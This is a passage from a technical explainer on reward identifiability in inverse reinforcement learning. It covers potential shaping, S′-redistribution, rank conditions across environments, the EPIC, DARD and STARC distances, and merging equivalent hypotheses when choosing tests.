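Other pairs can be told apart only by changing the odds. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1.2 or a gamble with two possible outcomes, after which the run ends. Candidate 1 gives a reward of 1 for either outcome. Candidate 2 gives 2 for the first outcome and 0 for the second.

At even odds, the gamble is worth 1 under both candidates, so an optimal agent takes the sure reward. If the first outcome has a probability of 0.9, the gamble is still worth 1 under candidate 1 but 1.8 under candidate 2, so the agent gambles only under candidate 2. Any probability above 0.6 separates the candidates in the same way. They differ by S′-redistribution. Changing the discount factor would not separate them, because it leaves the gamble's average reward at even odds unchanged.

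As in the bridge example, a judge who compares the two outcomes directly can distinguish this pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity whenever each source distinguishes some pair that the other does not. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities in a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several.

Whether new transition probabilities can expose potential shaping depends on the reward function's allowed inputs. Suppose going right in the A/B environment now leads to B only half the time and otherwise ends the run, with the discount factor still at 0.9. Under the original rewards, going right is worth 0.9, which is 0.1 less than going left.

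- If the shaped reward can depend on the next state, it is 1.5 for reaching B and −3 for ending the run. Going right is then worth −2.1 and going left −2. The gap is again 0.1, so the test doesn't separate the candidates.
- If the shaped reward depends only on the state and action, it is 1.5 for going right whatever happens next. Going right is then worth 0.15 and is much better than going left, so the test separates them.

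The first result holds in general because the theorem of Ng and colleagues covers every set of transition probabilities. An investigator who allows rewards to depend on the next state therefore cannot detect shaping by changing those probabilities alone. The next table shows which new tests can help with each change.

| Change that connects the candidates | Can a new discount factor separate them? | Can new transition probabilities separate them? |
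|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping, reward depends on the next state | Usually | No |
| Potential shaping, reward depends only on state and action | Usually | Usually |
| S′-redistribution | No | Usually |
| Positive scaling, with optimal choice | No | No |
| A constant added at every step, in runs that never end | No | No |

### Exact conditions for identifying the reward

An investigator can check in advance whether a given pair of environments is enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a maximum-causal-entropy agent whose reward depends on the state and action. They first describe the ambiguity in a single environment. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π with v as its value function:

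r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(S′)],

where the expectation is over the next state S′. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n unknowns remain.

Now suppose the investigator sees a second agent with the same reward function in another environment, or with another discount factor. The reward function must fit both policies. Cao and colleagues prove that the investigator can recover it up to a constant if the equations

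v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(S′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(S′)] for every state s and action a

hold only when v₁ or v₂ is the same in every state. The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The reward function remains ambiguous if some non-trivial change to it is potential shaping in both environments at once.

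For example, a robot can stay in its room or switch to the other one. Switching always works in environment 1, but in environment 2 the door jams half the time and the robot stays where it is. Both environments have the same discount factor. For the action "stay", the equations reduce to v₁(s) = v₂(s), so the values are the same in both environments. For "switch", the equations then require the value of the other room to equal the average over both rooms, so the two rooms have the same value. A door that sometimes jams is therefore enough to identify the reward function up to a constant.

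Checking such equations by hand is impractical in larger environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces the check to computing the rank of a matrix that represents the equations. The matrix has a row for each state and action and a column for each unknown value, and its rank is the number of independent columns. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. For three environments, the corresponding matrix needs a rank of 3n − 1.

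If only the discount factor changes, the test is simpler. The investigator subtracts each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank n − 1. With two states, the test is passed if one action changes where the agent is likely to go. With three states and two actions, the actions must have different effects in at least two states. The A/B environment fails because the agent has a choice only at A, which fits the earlier finding that x and y remain unknown.

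Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank. When the probabilities are estimated from data, noise will often make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank, so the rank alone is not a reliable test. Their paper gives a separate condition for estimated matrices.

Some reward functions cannot be told apart however many environments the investigator tests. This can happen when the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes over time without any influence from the agent or the rest of the environment. An agent may receive an extra reward whenever it rains, but if it cannot affect its exposure to rain, this reward never changes its choices. The ambiguity remains even if the investigator varies how often it rains. Rewards that depend only on a language model's prompt are similar, as long as the model's answers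 do not affect which prompts arrive later. To detect such a reward, the investigator needs a test in which the agent can control the variable.

An assumption about the reward function can sometimes replace additional tests. If the investigator knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few given features, there are fewer unknowns to determine. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case too. If no combination of the features equals a constant, the investigator may recover the reward function exactly.

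### Using the end of the run

A single environment can be enough to identify the reward function if the run has a fixed length. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers maximum-entropy agents that start from a known state in environments without randomness. The probability of each trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the probabilities of any two trajectories determine the difference in their total rewards. The reward for each step must then be worked out from these differences.

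The telescoping sum from the previous section shows when this is possible. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the total reward of a run that stops after T steps in state s_T. Unless s_T is a special terminal state, its potential need not be zero, and the change in total reward depends on where the run stops. Shaping therefore affects behaviour if the agent can influence where it ends up.

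Suppose a robot starts in room 1 of two rooms and must change rooms at every step of a ten-step run. It always ends back in room 1, so an extra reward of 1 for leaving room 1 and −1 for leaving room 2 adds nothing to the total. If the robot can also stay where it is, with no extra reward for staying, it can finish in room 2 and gain 1, so the extra reward now affects its behaviour.

Kim and colleagues state the condition in terms of a graph in which each state–action pair is a point, with arrows to the pairs that can follow it. They assume that a path leads from every point to every other. Given a long enough run, the investigator can then identify the reward for every step up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than one divides the length of every loop. A single action that leaves the agent where it is makes the graph aperiodic, so they advise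 scientists studying mice in a maze to let the mouse stand still. If the agent can reach any point in exactly T₀ steps, a run of 2T₀ steps is long enough.

The result does not hold for all random environments. Kim and colleagues give the example of one where every action leads to a uniformly random state. The agent cannot influence where it goes, so adding 10 units of reward to a state does not change its choices, however long the run.

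### How far equivalent candidates can disagree elsewhere

Merging two candidates because they agree in the available tests can be risky if the agent will later act in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function, any old and new sets of transition probabilities, and any target number for each state and action, there is a second reward function with two properties. It differs from the first only by S′-redistribution under the old probabilities, and its expected rewards under the new probabilities equal the targets wherever the probabilities have changed.

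The proof solves two linear equations for each state and action. In the gamble, let u and w be the rewards for the two outcomes. The gamble averages 1 under even odds if 0.5u + 0.5w = 1. If the odds shift to 0.51 and 0.49 and the target is −10, the second equation is 0.51u + 0.49w = −10, and the solution is u = −549 and w = 551. An agent with these rewards values the gamble at 1 in the original environment and at −10 in one that is almost the same. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

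Skalse and Abate strengthen this result with a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and has a maximum of 1. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, every equivalence class contains pairs of reward functions whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes. In the A/B environment, a potential of −1,000 at B and zero elsewhere doesn't affect choices at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, it makes going right worse by 10, enough to reverse the agent's choice.

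These disagreements require very large rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 2, moving 0.01 of probability from one outcome to another changes the average reward by at most 0.02. An investigator who can justify a limit on the size of rewards therefore has some protection against small changes in the environment. An investigator with a finite list of candidates can also calculate what each one predicts in the new environment, without considering every possible reward function.

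If rewards depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible and the theorem about transition probabilities does not apply. Potential shaping can still leave the reward function ambiguous, as in the example of the half-working "right" action, but the investigator can then use the rank conditions to find environments that remove the ambiguity.

### When to merge and when to widen

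Amin and Singh regard the ambiguity that survives every experiment as "in some ways" superficial, because the remaining reward functions are only different representations of the same incentives. This is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which assumes a narrower range of tests. Amin and Singh let the investigator use every environment, so the remaining reward functions imply the same behaviour in all of them. The theorem concerns an investigator who has seen behaviour under one set of transition probabilities and must predict it under another. Amin and Singh would call that ambiguity experimental, meaning that more tests could reduce it.

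Even representational ambiguity is harmless only if the agent chooses optimally and its runs never end, as Amin and Singh assume. As earlier examples showed, adding a constant to the reward can change behaviour when runs can end, and rescaling the reward can change behaviour when a noisy agent's β is known.

An investigator does not always need to identify the reward function fully. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which rewards learned from several environments produce an optimal policy in a new one, even though the reward function remains ambiguous. For example, an investigator who does not know how much an agent likes rain can still predict its behaviour wherever the agent cannot control its exposure to rain.

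The investigator should therefore compare the candidates in every environment where the prediction will matter, including those too expensive or dangerous to use as tests. If the candidates agree in all of them, merging loses nothing of practical value. If they disagree in an environment the investigator can build, that environment belongs in the test class. If they disagree only where the investigator cannot test, the investigator can still merge them when choosing tests, but should keep both predictions for that environment and treat the difference as unresolved.

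## Finding which hypotheses are equivalent

The investigator has to find equivalent candidates before merging them. An algebraic proof can cover every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Comparing predicted behaviour covers only the environments the investigator solves, and simulation only puts an upper bound on the difference between two candidates. These weaker methods are still useful because two candidates can predict the same behaviour in the available tests without meeting the algebraic condition.

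### Solving for the change that connects two candidates

Scaling and potential shaping turn R₁ into R₂ if there are a positive number λ and a potential Φ for which

R₂(s, a, s′) = λ R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every step.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines equivalence by this equation because reward functions that satisfy it have the same optimal policies for all transition probabilities and starting states. The investigator knows both reward functions, so the only unknowns are λ and one potential per state, and the equations are linear in them.

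In the A/B environment, let R₁ be the original rewards (1 for "left", 0 for "right" and 2 for the exit) and R₂ the shaped ones (−2, 1.5 and −3). The end has a potential of zero, which leaves three equations:

- left: −2 = λ − Φ(A)
- right: 1.5 = 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A)
- exit: −3 = 2λ − Φ(B).

The solution is λ = 1, Φ(A) = 3 and Φ(B) = 5, so the two candidates are equivalent. If R₂ instead gave 1, 0 and 1, the only solution would have λ = −0.125. A negative λ reverses the agent's preferences, so that pair is not equivalent.

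Linear-programming software can run this test by maximising λ subject to the equations. The candidates are equivalent if the equations have a solution and the maximum is positive. If the investigator knows β and assumes Boltzmann choice, scaling is not allowed, so λ must be 1.

When the rewards contain rounding errors, the equations may have no exact solution. The investigator can then look for the λ ≥ 0 and Φ that minimise

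Σ [λ R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − R₂(s, a, s′)]², summed over all steps.

A minimum of practically zero with λ clearly above zero indicates equivalence. R₂ has to keep its original scale because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, every pair would come arbitrarily close together near zero if both reward functions could shrink. The size of the minimum also depends on the units of R₂, so they divide the remaining distance by the distance that would remain if R₁ were zero everywhere. The result can depend on which candidate is used as R₁. In environments too large for exact calculation, they search for the potential with a neural network, which can give badly wrong results. For one equivalent pair, the method gave a distance of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the true distance was 0.

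These equations do not allow for S′-redistribution, which changes how the reward depends on the next state but preserves its average. To include it, the investigator replaces each reward with its average r(s, a) over the possible next states and solves

r₂(s, a) = λ r₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) for every state and action.

With 100 states and four actions, this gives 400 equations in 101 unknowns. Skalse and Abate prove that a solution with positive λ exists exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Because the averages depend on the transition probabilities, the investigator has to solve the equations again for each environment in the test class. Φ can differ between environments, and so can λ unless a known β fixes it at 1.

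Two candidates can lead to the same optimal behaviour without ranking all policies the same way. Suppose the agent at A can also go down, which ends the run. Candidate 1 gives 1 for "left" and 1.4 for "down", and candidate 2 swaps these rewards. Going right is worth 1.8 under both, so an optimal agent goes right. But the equations have no solution, because the gap between "right" and "left" requires λ = 0.5 and the gap between "right" and "down" requires λ = 2.

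For optimal agents, two candidates are equivalent exactly when they are related by the optimality-preserving transformation described earlier, which is easy to check. The investigator finds the optimal actions under candidate 1 and assumes they are also optimal under candidate 2. This determines the value of each state under candidate 2, here 2 for B and 1.8 for A. The candidates are equivalent if every other action is worth strictly less than the state in which it is taken. "Left" is worth 1.4 and "down" is worth 1, so these candidates are equivalent.

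### Canonical forms

Comparing a thousand candidates in pairs requires solving 499,500 systems of equations. With a canonical form, the investigator does only one calculation per candidate and then looks for matching results. Researchers usually also measure the distance between canonical forms. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this distance should be a pseudometric, which, unlike an ordinary distance, can be zero for two different functions.

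Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The investigator chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, draws S and S′ independently from the first and A from the second, and computes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, γ²m − γΦ(s′) to the second, Φ(s) − γm to the third, and γm − γ²m to the last. These sum to zero, so shaping doesn't change the result.

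The EPIC distance between two candidates is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their canonical forms over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is 0 when the correlation is perfectly positive and 1 when it is perfectly negative. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance, although the constant can matter if runs can end.

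EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so it can detect differences that appear only in other environments. Gleave and colleagues give an example on a nine-square grid, where two reward functions have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth taking a route with a small penalty to avoid falling off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27.

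The result depends on which steps the investigator samples. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward function for a maze that matched the true one except near a faraway "mirage", where it gave a larger reward than at the real goal. The measured distance between the two functions was only 0.017 when the steps came from an agent moving at random, and 0.00005 when they came from an expert, because neither agent often went near the mirage. The distance rose to 0.397 when the steps came from an agent that switched between the two ways of moving.

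EPIC also needs rewards for impossible steps. This is no problem if a candidate is an explicit formula, but a reward function learned from data may give arbitrary values for steps it never encountered in training. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses

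C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state the agent can reach from s, and S″ one it can reach from s′. The potentials cancel as before, and the last step again measures correlation. In experiments with learned reward functions in two simulated physical environments, DARD reflected their similarity better than EPIC did.

The last term of DARD can still involve impossible steps, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give an example with three states in a ring, where every action moves the agent to the next state. Two reward functions are zero for every possible step and differ only for impossible ones. Both make the agent indifferent between all policies, but DARD gives them a positive distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues add that nobody has shown that reward functions with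 the same DARD form are equivalent, so a distance of zero does not prove equivalence.

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes S′-redistribution, which can cause errors in both directions. Suppose that only one action in one state earns a reward. Candidate 1 gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and candidate 2 swaps the two amounts. Both favour policies that take this action early and often, so they rank policies in the same order whatever the transition probabilities. Yet the EPIC distance between the two candidates is positive.

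Conversely, the EPIC distance can be close to zero even when two candidates lead to opposite choices. Suppose an agent can stand still for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Candidate 1 gives the outcomes rewards of 1,001 and −999, and candidate 2 gives them 999 and −1,001. The rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but the gamble is worth 1 on average under candidate 1 and −1 under candidate 2, so only an agent with candidate 1's rewards takes it. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in every environment.

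### A canonical form based on values

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also removes S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues give a simple canonical form for it. The investigator chooses any reference policy π, uses the same one for every candidate, and computes

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γVπ(S′)] − Vπ(s),

where Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under the reference policy. This measures how much better an action is than what the reference policy does on average. Shaping lowers Vπ(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the change in the reward, and taking the average over next states removes S′-redistribution.

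In the A/B environment, suppose the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability. Under the original rewards, B is worth 2, so A is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 2 = 1.4. Under the shaped rewards, B is worth −3, and A is worth ½ × (−2) + ½ × (1.5 − 2.7) = −1.6.

| Action | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Original rewards times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 | −2 + 1.6 = −0.4 | −4 |
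| Right | 0 + 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 | 1.5 − 2.7 + 1.6 = 0.4 | 4 |
| Exit | 2 − 2 = 0 | −3 + 3 = 0 | 0 |

The original and shaped rewards have the same canonical form. Dividing each column by its largest absolute value gives −1, 1 and 0 in all three, so the tenfold version matches too. If β is known, the investigator should skip this division. A candidate whose canonical form is zero everywhere ranks all policies equally and needs no division.

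The investigator then measures the distance between the scaled forms. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, where regret is the return lost by following one reward function when the other is correct. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

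STARC is less reliable for finding equivalent candidates when the investigator has to estimate it from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was zero. The estimated distance from the original was 1.38 for a randomly generated reward function and 1.71 for the original's exact opposite. They think the estimate for the shaped copy was too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so random errors cannot cancel. The estimates put the candidates in the right order, but an investigator looking for values near zero would have missed the equivalent pair.

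| Method | Changes it ignores | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scaling, constants | Rewards for all steps, including impossible ones | Does not remove S′-redistribution |
| DARD | Shaping, scaling, constants | A model of the transitions | A distance of zero is not known to imply equivalence |
| STARC | Shaping, scaling, S′-redistribution | Transition probabilities, or samples from them | Must be recomputed for each environment, and sampling errors can hide a zero |

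### Comparing sets of optimal actions

If the agent chooses optimally and the test class is a manageable list of environments, the investigator can directly compare the behaviour each hypothesis predicts. A standard way to compute that behaviour is value iteration, which starts with any values for the states and repeatedly replaces V(s) with the largest value of E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] over the available actions. Once the values stop changing, the actions that achieve the maximum are optimal.

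The investigator should record all optimal actions in each state, since a program that returns a single policy can hide a difference between candidates. Suppose two candidate reward functions both give 1 for "left" and 0 for "right" in the A/B environment, but the first gives 10/9 for the exit and the second gives 1. Under the first, going right is worth 0.9 × 10/9 = 1, the same as going left. Under the second, going right is worth 0.9, so only "left" is optimal. A program that breaks ties in favour of "left" returns "left" for both candidates. But an agent that takes every optimal action with positive probability sometimes goes right under the first candidate and never does under the second.

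Ties can also make equivalent candidates look different. If the investigator adds a shaping term to the first candidate, the two actions remain equally good, but a rounding error may make "right" look slightly better. The program then returns different policies for the original and shaped candidates. To avoid this, the investigator can count an action as optimal if its value is within, say, 10⁻⁹ of the best, provided that the calculation is more accurate than that.

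Another reason Skalse and Abate compare sets of optimal actions is that an optimal agent's exact probabilities for tied actions normally carry no information about its reward function. They therefore record which actions the agent takes and ignore how often it takes them. A Boltzmann agent's probabilities do carry that information, so the investigator should compare the advantages of all actions instead.

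With ten candidates and 50 environments, this method requires 500 solutions. The investigator can list each candidate's optimal actions in every environment and group the candidates whose lists are identical, without comparing every pair. If a test records only the agent's path, the lists should leave out actions in states that an optimal agent never visits.

This comparison finds pairs that the test for identical policy rankings misses, such as the two candidates that swap the rewards for "left" and "down". But it covers only the environments on the list. For example, the two reward functions on the nine-square grid match when every move succeeds, so an investigator who never included a slippery grid would treat them as one hypothesis.

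### What rollouts can rule out

When the environment is too large to solve, the investigator must simulate the agent under each candidate. If the simulations show no difference, the number of runs limits how probable a missed difference could be. If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn), which falls to 5% at p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without the event, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most about 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs.

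To apply this limit to a pair of candidates, the investigator can run both simulations with the same random numbers. Identical policies then produce identical runs. If none of 300 pairs differs, the probability that a pair differs is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The total variation distance between the predicted behaviours cannot exceed this probability, so it has the same limit.

The limit applies to one environment at a time. Across 50 environments, some of the limits could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident that all of them hold, the investigator can allow each limit a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which requires about 690 pairs of runs per environment for a limit of 1%.

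Drawing a new environment at random for each run does not avoid this problem. If 300 such runs show no difference, up to about 1% of the environments may still separate the candidates perfectly, and any one of those would be the best test available. Simulations are therefore better spent searching for a separating environment, as in the matrix of pairwise maxima, than sampling at random.

Rollouts often come from a policy that a learning program has found, which adds another source of error. Gleave and colleagues warn that the program may fail to find a good policy even when the reward function is good. Shaping can make learning easier, so the program may succeed with one candidate and fail with an equivalent one, producing different rollouts. Candidates that aren't equivalent can also produce matching rollouts. If one candidate ranks three states A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, both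 send the agent to A, and their rollouts differ only if A becomes unavailable.

### Candidates that are almost equivalent

Because of sampling and rounding, the measured distance between two candidates is rarely exactly zero, so investigators need a tolerance below which they treat two candidates as the same. But a tolerance does not define an equivalence relation. Suppose the agent goes right with probability 0.50 under candidate 1, 0.54 under candidate 2 and 0.58 under candidate 3. With a tolerance of 0.05, candidate 2 counts as the same as candidates 1 and 3, since it is 0.04 from each, but candidates 1 and 3 count as different because they are 0.08 apart.

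Telling 0.50 from 0.54 with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 1,700 trials, while telling 0.50 from 0.58 takes about 420. An investigator who can run only 1,000 trials can therefore tell candidate 1 from candidate 3, but cannot tell either of them from candidate 2.

Any way of forming groups has to deal with such chains, and the common ones do so differently.

| Rule for forming groups | Groups in the example | Error it risks |
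|---|---|---|
| Join any two candidates within the tolerance, along with everything already joined to them | {1, 2, 3} | Puts very different candidates together |
| Require every pair in a group to be within the tolerance | {1, 2} and {3}, or {1} and {2, 3} | Keeps very similar candidates apart |
| Pick a representative and add every candidate within the tolerance | {1, 2, 3} around candidate 2, or {1, 2} and {3} around candidate 1 | Result depends on the representative |
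| Round each prediction to the nearest 0.05 | {1}, {2} and {3} | Splits similar candidates on either side of a rounding boundary |

Joining neighbours is the riskiest rule for a long list. Eleven candidates with probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and so on to 0.90 would form a single group, even though a test separates the first and last by 0.40. Using a representative limits this error, because two members of a group can then differ by at most twice the tolerance. Keeping similar candidates apart creates a different problem, because no test can score more than 0.04 on the max-min criterion if candidates 2 and 3 stay in separate groups.

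A tolerance t is safe if no two candidates in the list are more than t but at most 2t apart. If candidates 1 and 2 are within t of each other, and so are 2 and 3, the triangle inequality limits the distance between 1 and 3 to 2t. Since no distance falls between t and 2t, 1 and 3 must also be within t of each other. All the rules in the table except rounding then give the same groups. This requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as total variation, EPIC and STARC do. Squared differences do not, so for them the empty range has to extend from t to 4t.

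The investigator should apply the tolerance to predicted behaviour, because a small distance between reward functions doesn't guarantee similar actions. Suppose an optimal agent chooses once among three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.999 and 0 under one candidate and 1, 1.001 and 0 under another. The STARC distance is tiny, and an agent that optimised the wrong candidate would lose only 0.001 of reward. But the agent takes the first action under one candidate and the second under the other, so a single trial distinguishes them.

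## Merging equivalent hypotheses and choosing the next test

An investigator who knows which candidates are equivalent can remove the stall by treating each equivalence class as a single hypothesis. Some methods for choosing tests assume this step has already been done. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) assume that no two hypotheses predict the same outcomes in all tests, and say that this assumption loses no generality. That is true only if the investigator has already merged hypotheses that make identical predictions.

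### The procedure

1. Fix the test class and the behavioural model, including the discount factor and, for a noisy agent, whether β is known.
2. Sort the candidates into equivalence classes, using one of the methods in the previous section.
3. Choose one member of each class to represent it. Any member will do, because they all make the same predictions.
4. Give each class the sum of its members' probabilities.
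5. Calculate the separation between each pair of representatives, and choose the test or mixture of tests for which the smallest separation is largest.
6. Run the test and update the class probabilities by Bayes' theorem.
7. Set aside any class whose probability is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 1%. Stop if one class remains, and otherwise return to step 5.

The max-min criterion now takes its minimum only over pairs from different classes, so the zeros inside a class no longer affect the score. Merging also reduces the calculation, because a thousand candidates that fall into 20 classes leave only 190 pairs to compare.

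The new score is positive if, for each pair of classes, some test separates them and the investigator can use mixtures. As with single candidates, this is because a mixture that draws with equal probability from the best test for each pair separates every pair. Without mixtures, the score can still be zero, as it was for the green-door robot.

Step 7 needs a limit because a noisy agent's behaviour rarely rules out a class completely. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when outcomes are noisy, the probability of error stays above zero even if the investigator runs every test. The investigator should keep updating the probabilities of the classes they have set aside, and bring a class back if its probability rises above the limit. A program should check whether only one class remains before it calculates a score, because a single class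 forms no pairs and the minimum of an empty list is undefined.

### Identification as finding the class

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider a reward function identified once its equivalence class is known. In their setting, a person performs a series of tasks. The person's own reward function θ, which might include courtesy towards other drivers, is unknown and stays the same across tasks. Each task adds a known reward R, such as a reward for parking the car, and the person acts optimally for θ + R. Two reward functions are equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment and for every task reward.

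They prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal because the tasks never end. Conversely, if θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, the task reward R = −θ′ can distinguish them. An agent with θ′ receives a total of zero in every state, so all policies are optimal. An agent with θ receives more in some state j than in some state i. If the agent at i can either stay there or move to j permanently, staying is optimal under θ′ but not under θ.

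This leaves less ambiguity than the earlier result of Amin and Singh, in which the scale of the reward function also remained unknown. Adding a task reward of known size helps reveal the scale. Suppose a driver values passing a lake at either 1 or 10, and the other road is worth 0. If the investigator adds a task reward of −5 for passing the lake, the lake road is worth −4 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the driver takes it only in the second case. The comparison works only if the driver values the task reward at its stated amount.

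Amin and colleagues choose a representative of each class by picking a reference state and subtracting its reward from every state's reward, so that the reference state's reward becomes zero. For example, if the first state is the reference, the rewards (4, 5, 7) and (1, 2, 4) both become (0, 1, 3).

The investigator can then find the remaining rewards by binary search. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there. The task reward is zero in the reference state, so the agent stays in state s if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Suppose θ(s) is 0.3 and the investigator knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

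- With R(s) = 0 the agent stays, so θ(s) is at least 0.
- With R(s) = −0.5 it leaves, so θ(s) is at most 0.5.
- With R(s) = −0.25 it stays, so θ(s) is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Each task halves the range for all states at once, so seven tasks are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

The classes can be larger if the investigator can change the task reward but not the environment. A policy's value is the sum of θ(s) + R(s) over states, weighted by the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state. If extra rewards v(s) have the same weighted sum under every policy, adding v to θ changes every policy's value equally, so the investigator can't detect v by changing the task reward. A constant v is one example, because the shares always add up to one. Another is a bonus for being indoors, in an environment where the agent spends half its discounted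 time indoors whatever it does.

Amin and colleagues describe the ambiguity within an equivalence class as "merely representational and of no real consequence". This is justified for their definition of equivalence, which covers every environment, but not for equivalence defined over a narrower class of tests.

### An example with three classes

Suppose three of five candidates are equivalent and form class A, while classes B and C have one member each. The investigator can choose between two tests. The separations in the table are invented. They can exceed 1 because the measure, like the distance Ward and colleagues use, has no upper limit.

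| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of A and B | 1 | 2 |
| Separation of A and C | 1 | 2 |
| Separation of B and C | 6 | 1.2 |
| Smallest, before merging | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of ten pairs, before merging | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Smallest, after merging | 1 | 1.2 |
| Mean of three pairs, after merging | 2.67 | 1.73 |

The five candidates form ten pairs. Three pairs lie inside class A and have a separation of zero in both tests, so the max-min criterion stalls. Of the other seven pairs, three connect A with B, three connect A with C, and one connects B with C. The mean separation is (3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 6)/10 = 1.2 for test 1 and (3 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 1.2)/10 = 1.32 for test 2.

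After merging, each pair of classes counts once. The max-min criterion no longer stalls and selects test 2, whose smallest separation is 1.2. The plain average now selects test 1 instead of test 2.

The average switches because the duplicates had tripled the weight of the pairs that involve A. If A had only two members, the means before merging would be 1.67 for test 1 and 1.53 for test 2, so the average would select test 1. Adding a third version of the same hypothesis changes the choice, even though the agent and the tests stay the same. Duplicates do not stall the averaged criterion, but with equal weights they can still distort its choice.

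A mixture does better than either test on the max-min criterion. If the investigator uses test 1 with probability p and test 2 otherwise, the separation is 2 − p between class A and each of the other two classes, and 1.2 + 4.8p between B and C. These are equal, at about 1.86, when p ≈ 0.14, which is roughly one run of test 1 for every six of test 2.

The best test changes as the investigator sets classes aside. If C is set aside, test 2 is better at separating A from B. If A is set aside instead, test 1 is much better, because it separates B from C by 6.

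### Averages weighted by probability

The averaged criterion doesn't change its ranking of tests if the investigator weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities. Before merging, the score of test e is

Σ P(i) P(j) D(e; i, j), summed over all pairs i < j.

Pairs inside a class add nothing, because their separation is zero. For two different classes K and L, every pair with one member in each has the same separation, D(e; K, L), because the separation depends only on predicted behaviour. The products P(i)P(j) for these pairs add up to P(K)P(L), where P(K) is the total probability of K's members. The score is therefore equal to

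Σ P(K) P(L) D(e; K, L), summed over all pairs of classes,

which is the score after merging. If the investigator rescales the weights so that they add up to one, the scores before and after merging differ by a constant factor. This factor is the same for every test, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose each of the five candidates in the example has probability 0.2, so the classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Test 1 scores 0.12 × 1 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.04 × 6 = 0.48, and test 2 scores 0.12 × 2 + 0.12 × 2 + 0.04 × 1.2 = 0.528. The criterion selects test 2 before and after merging.

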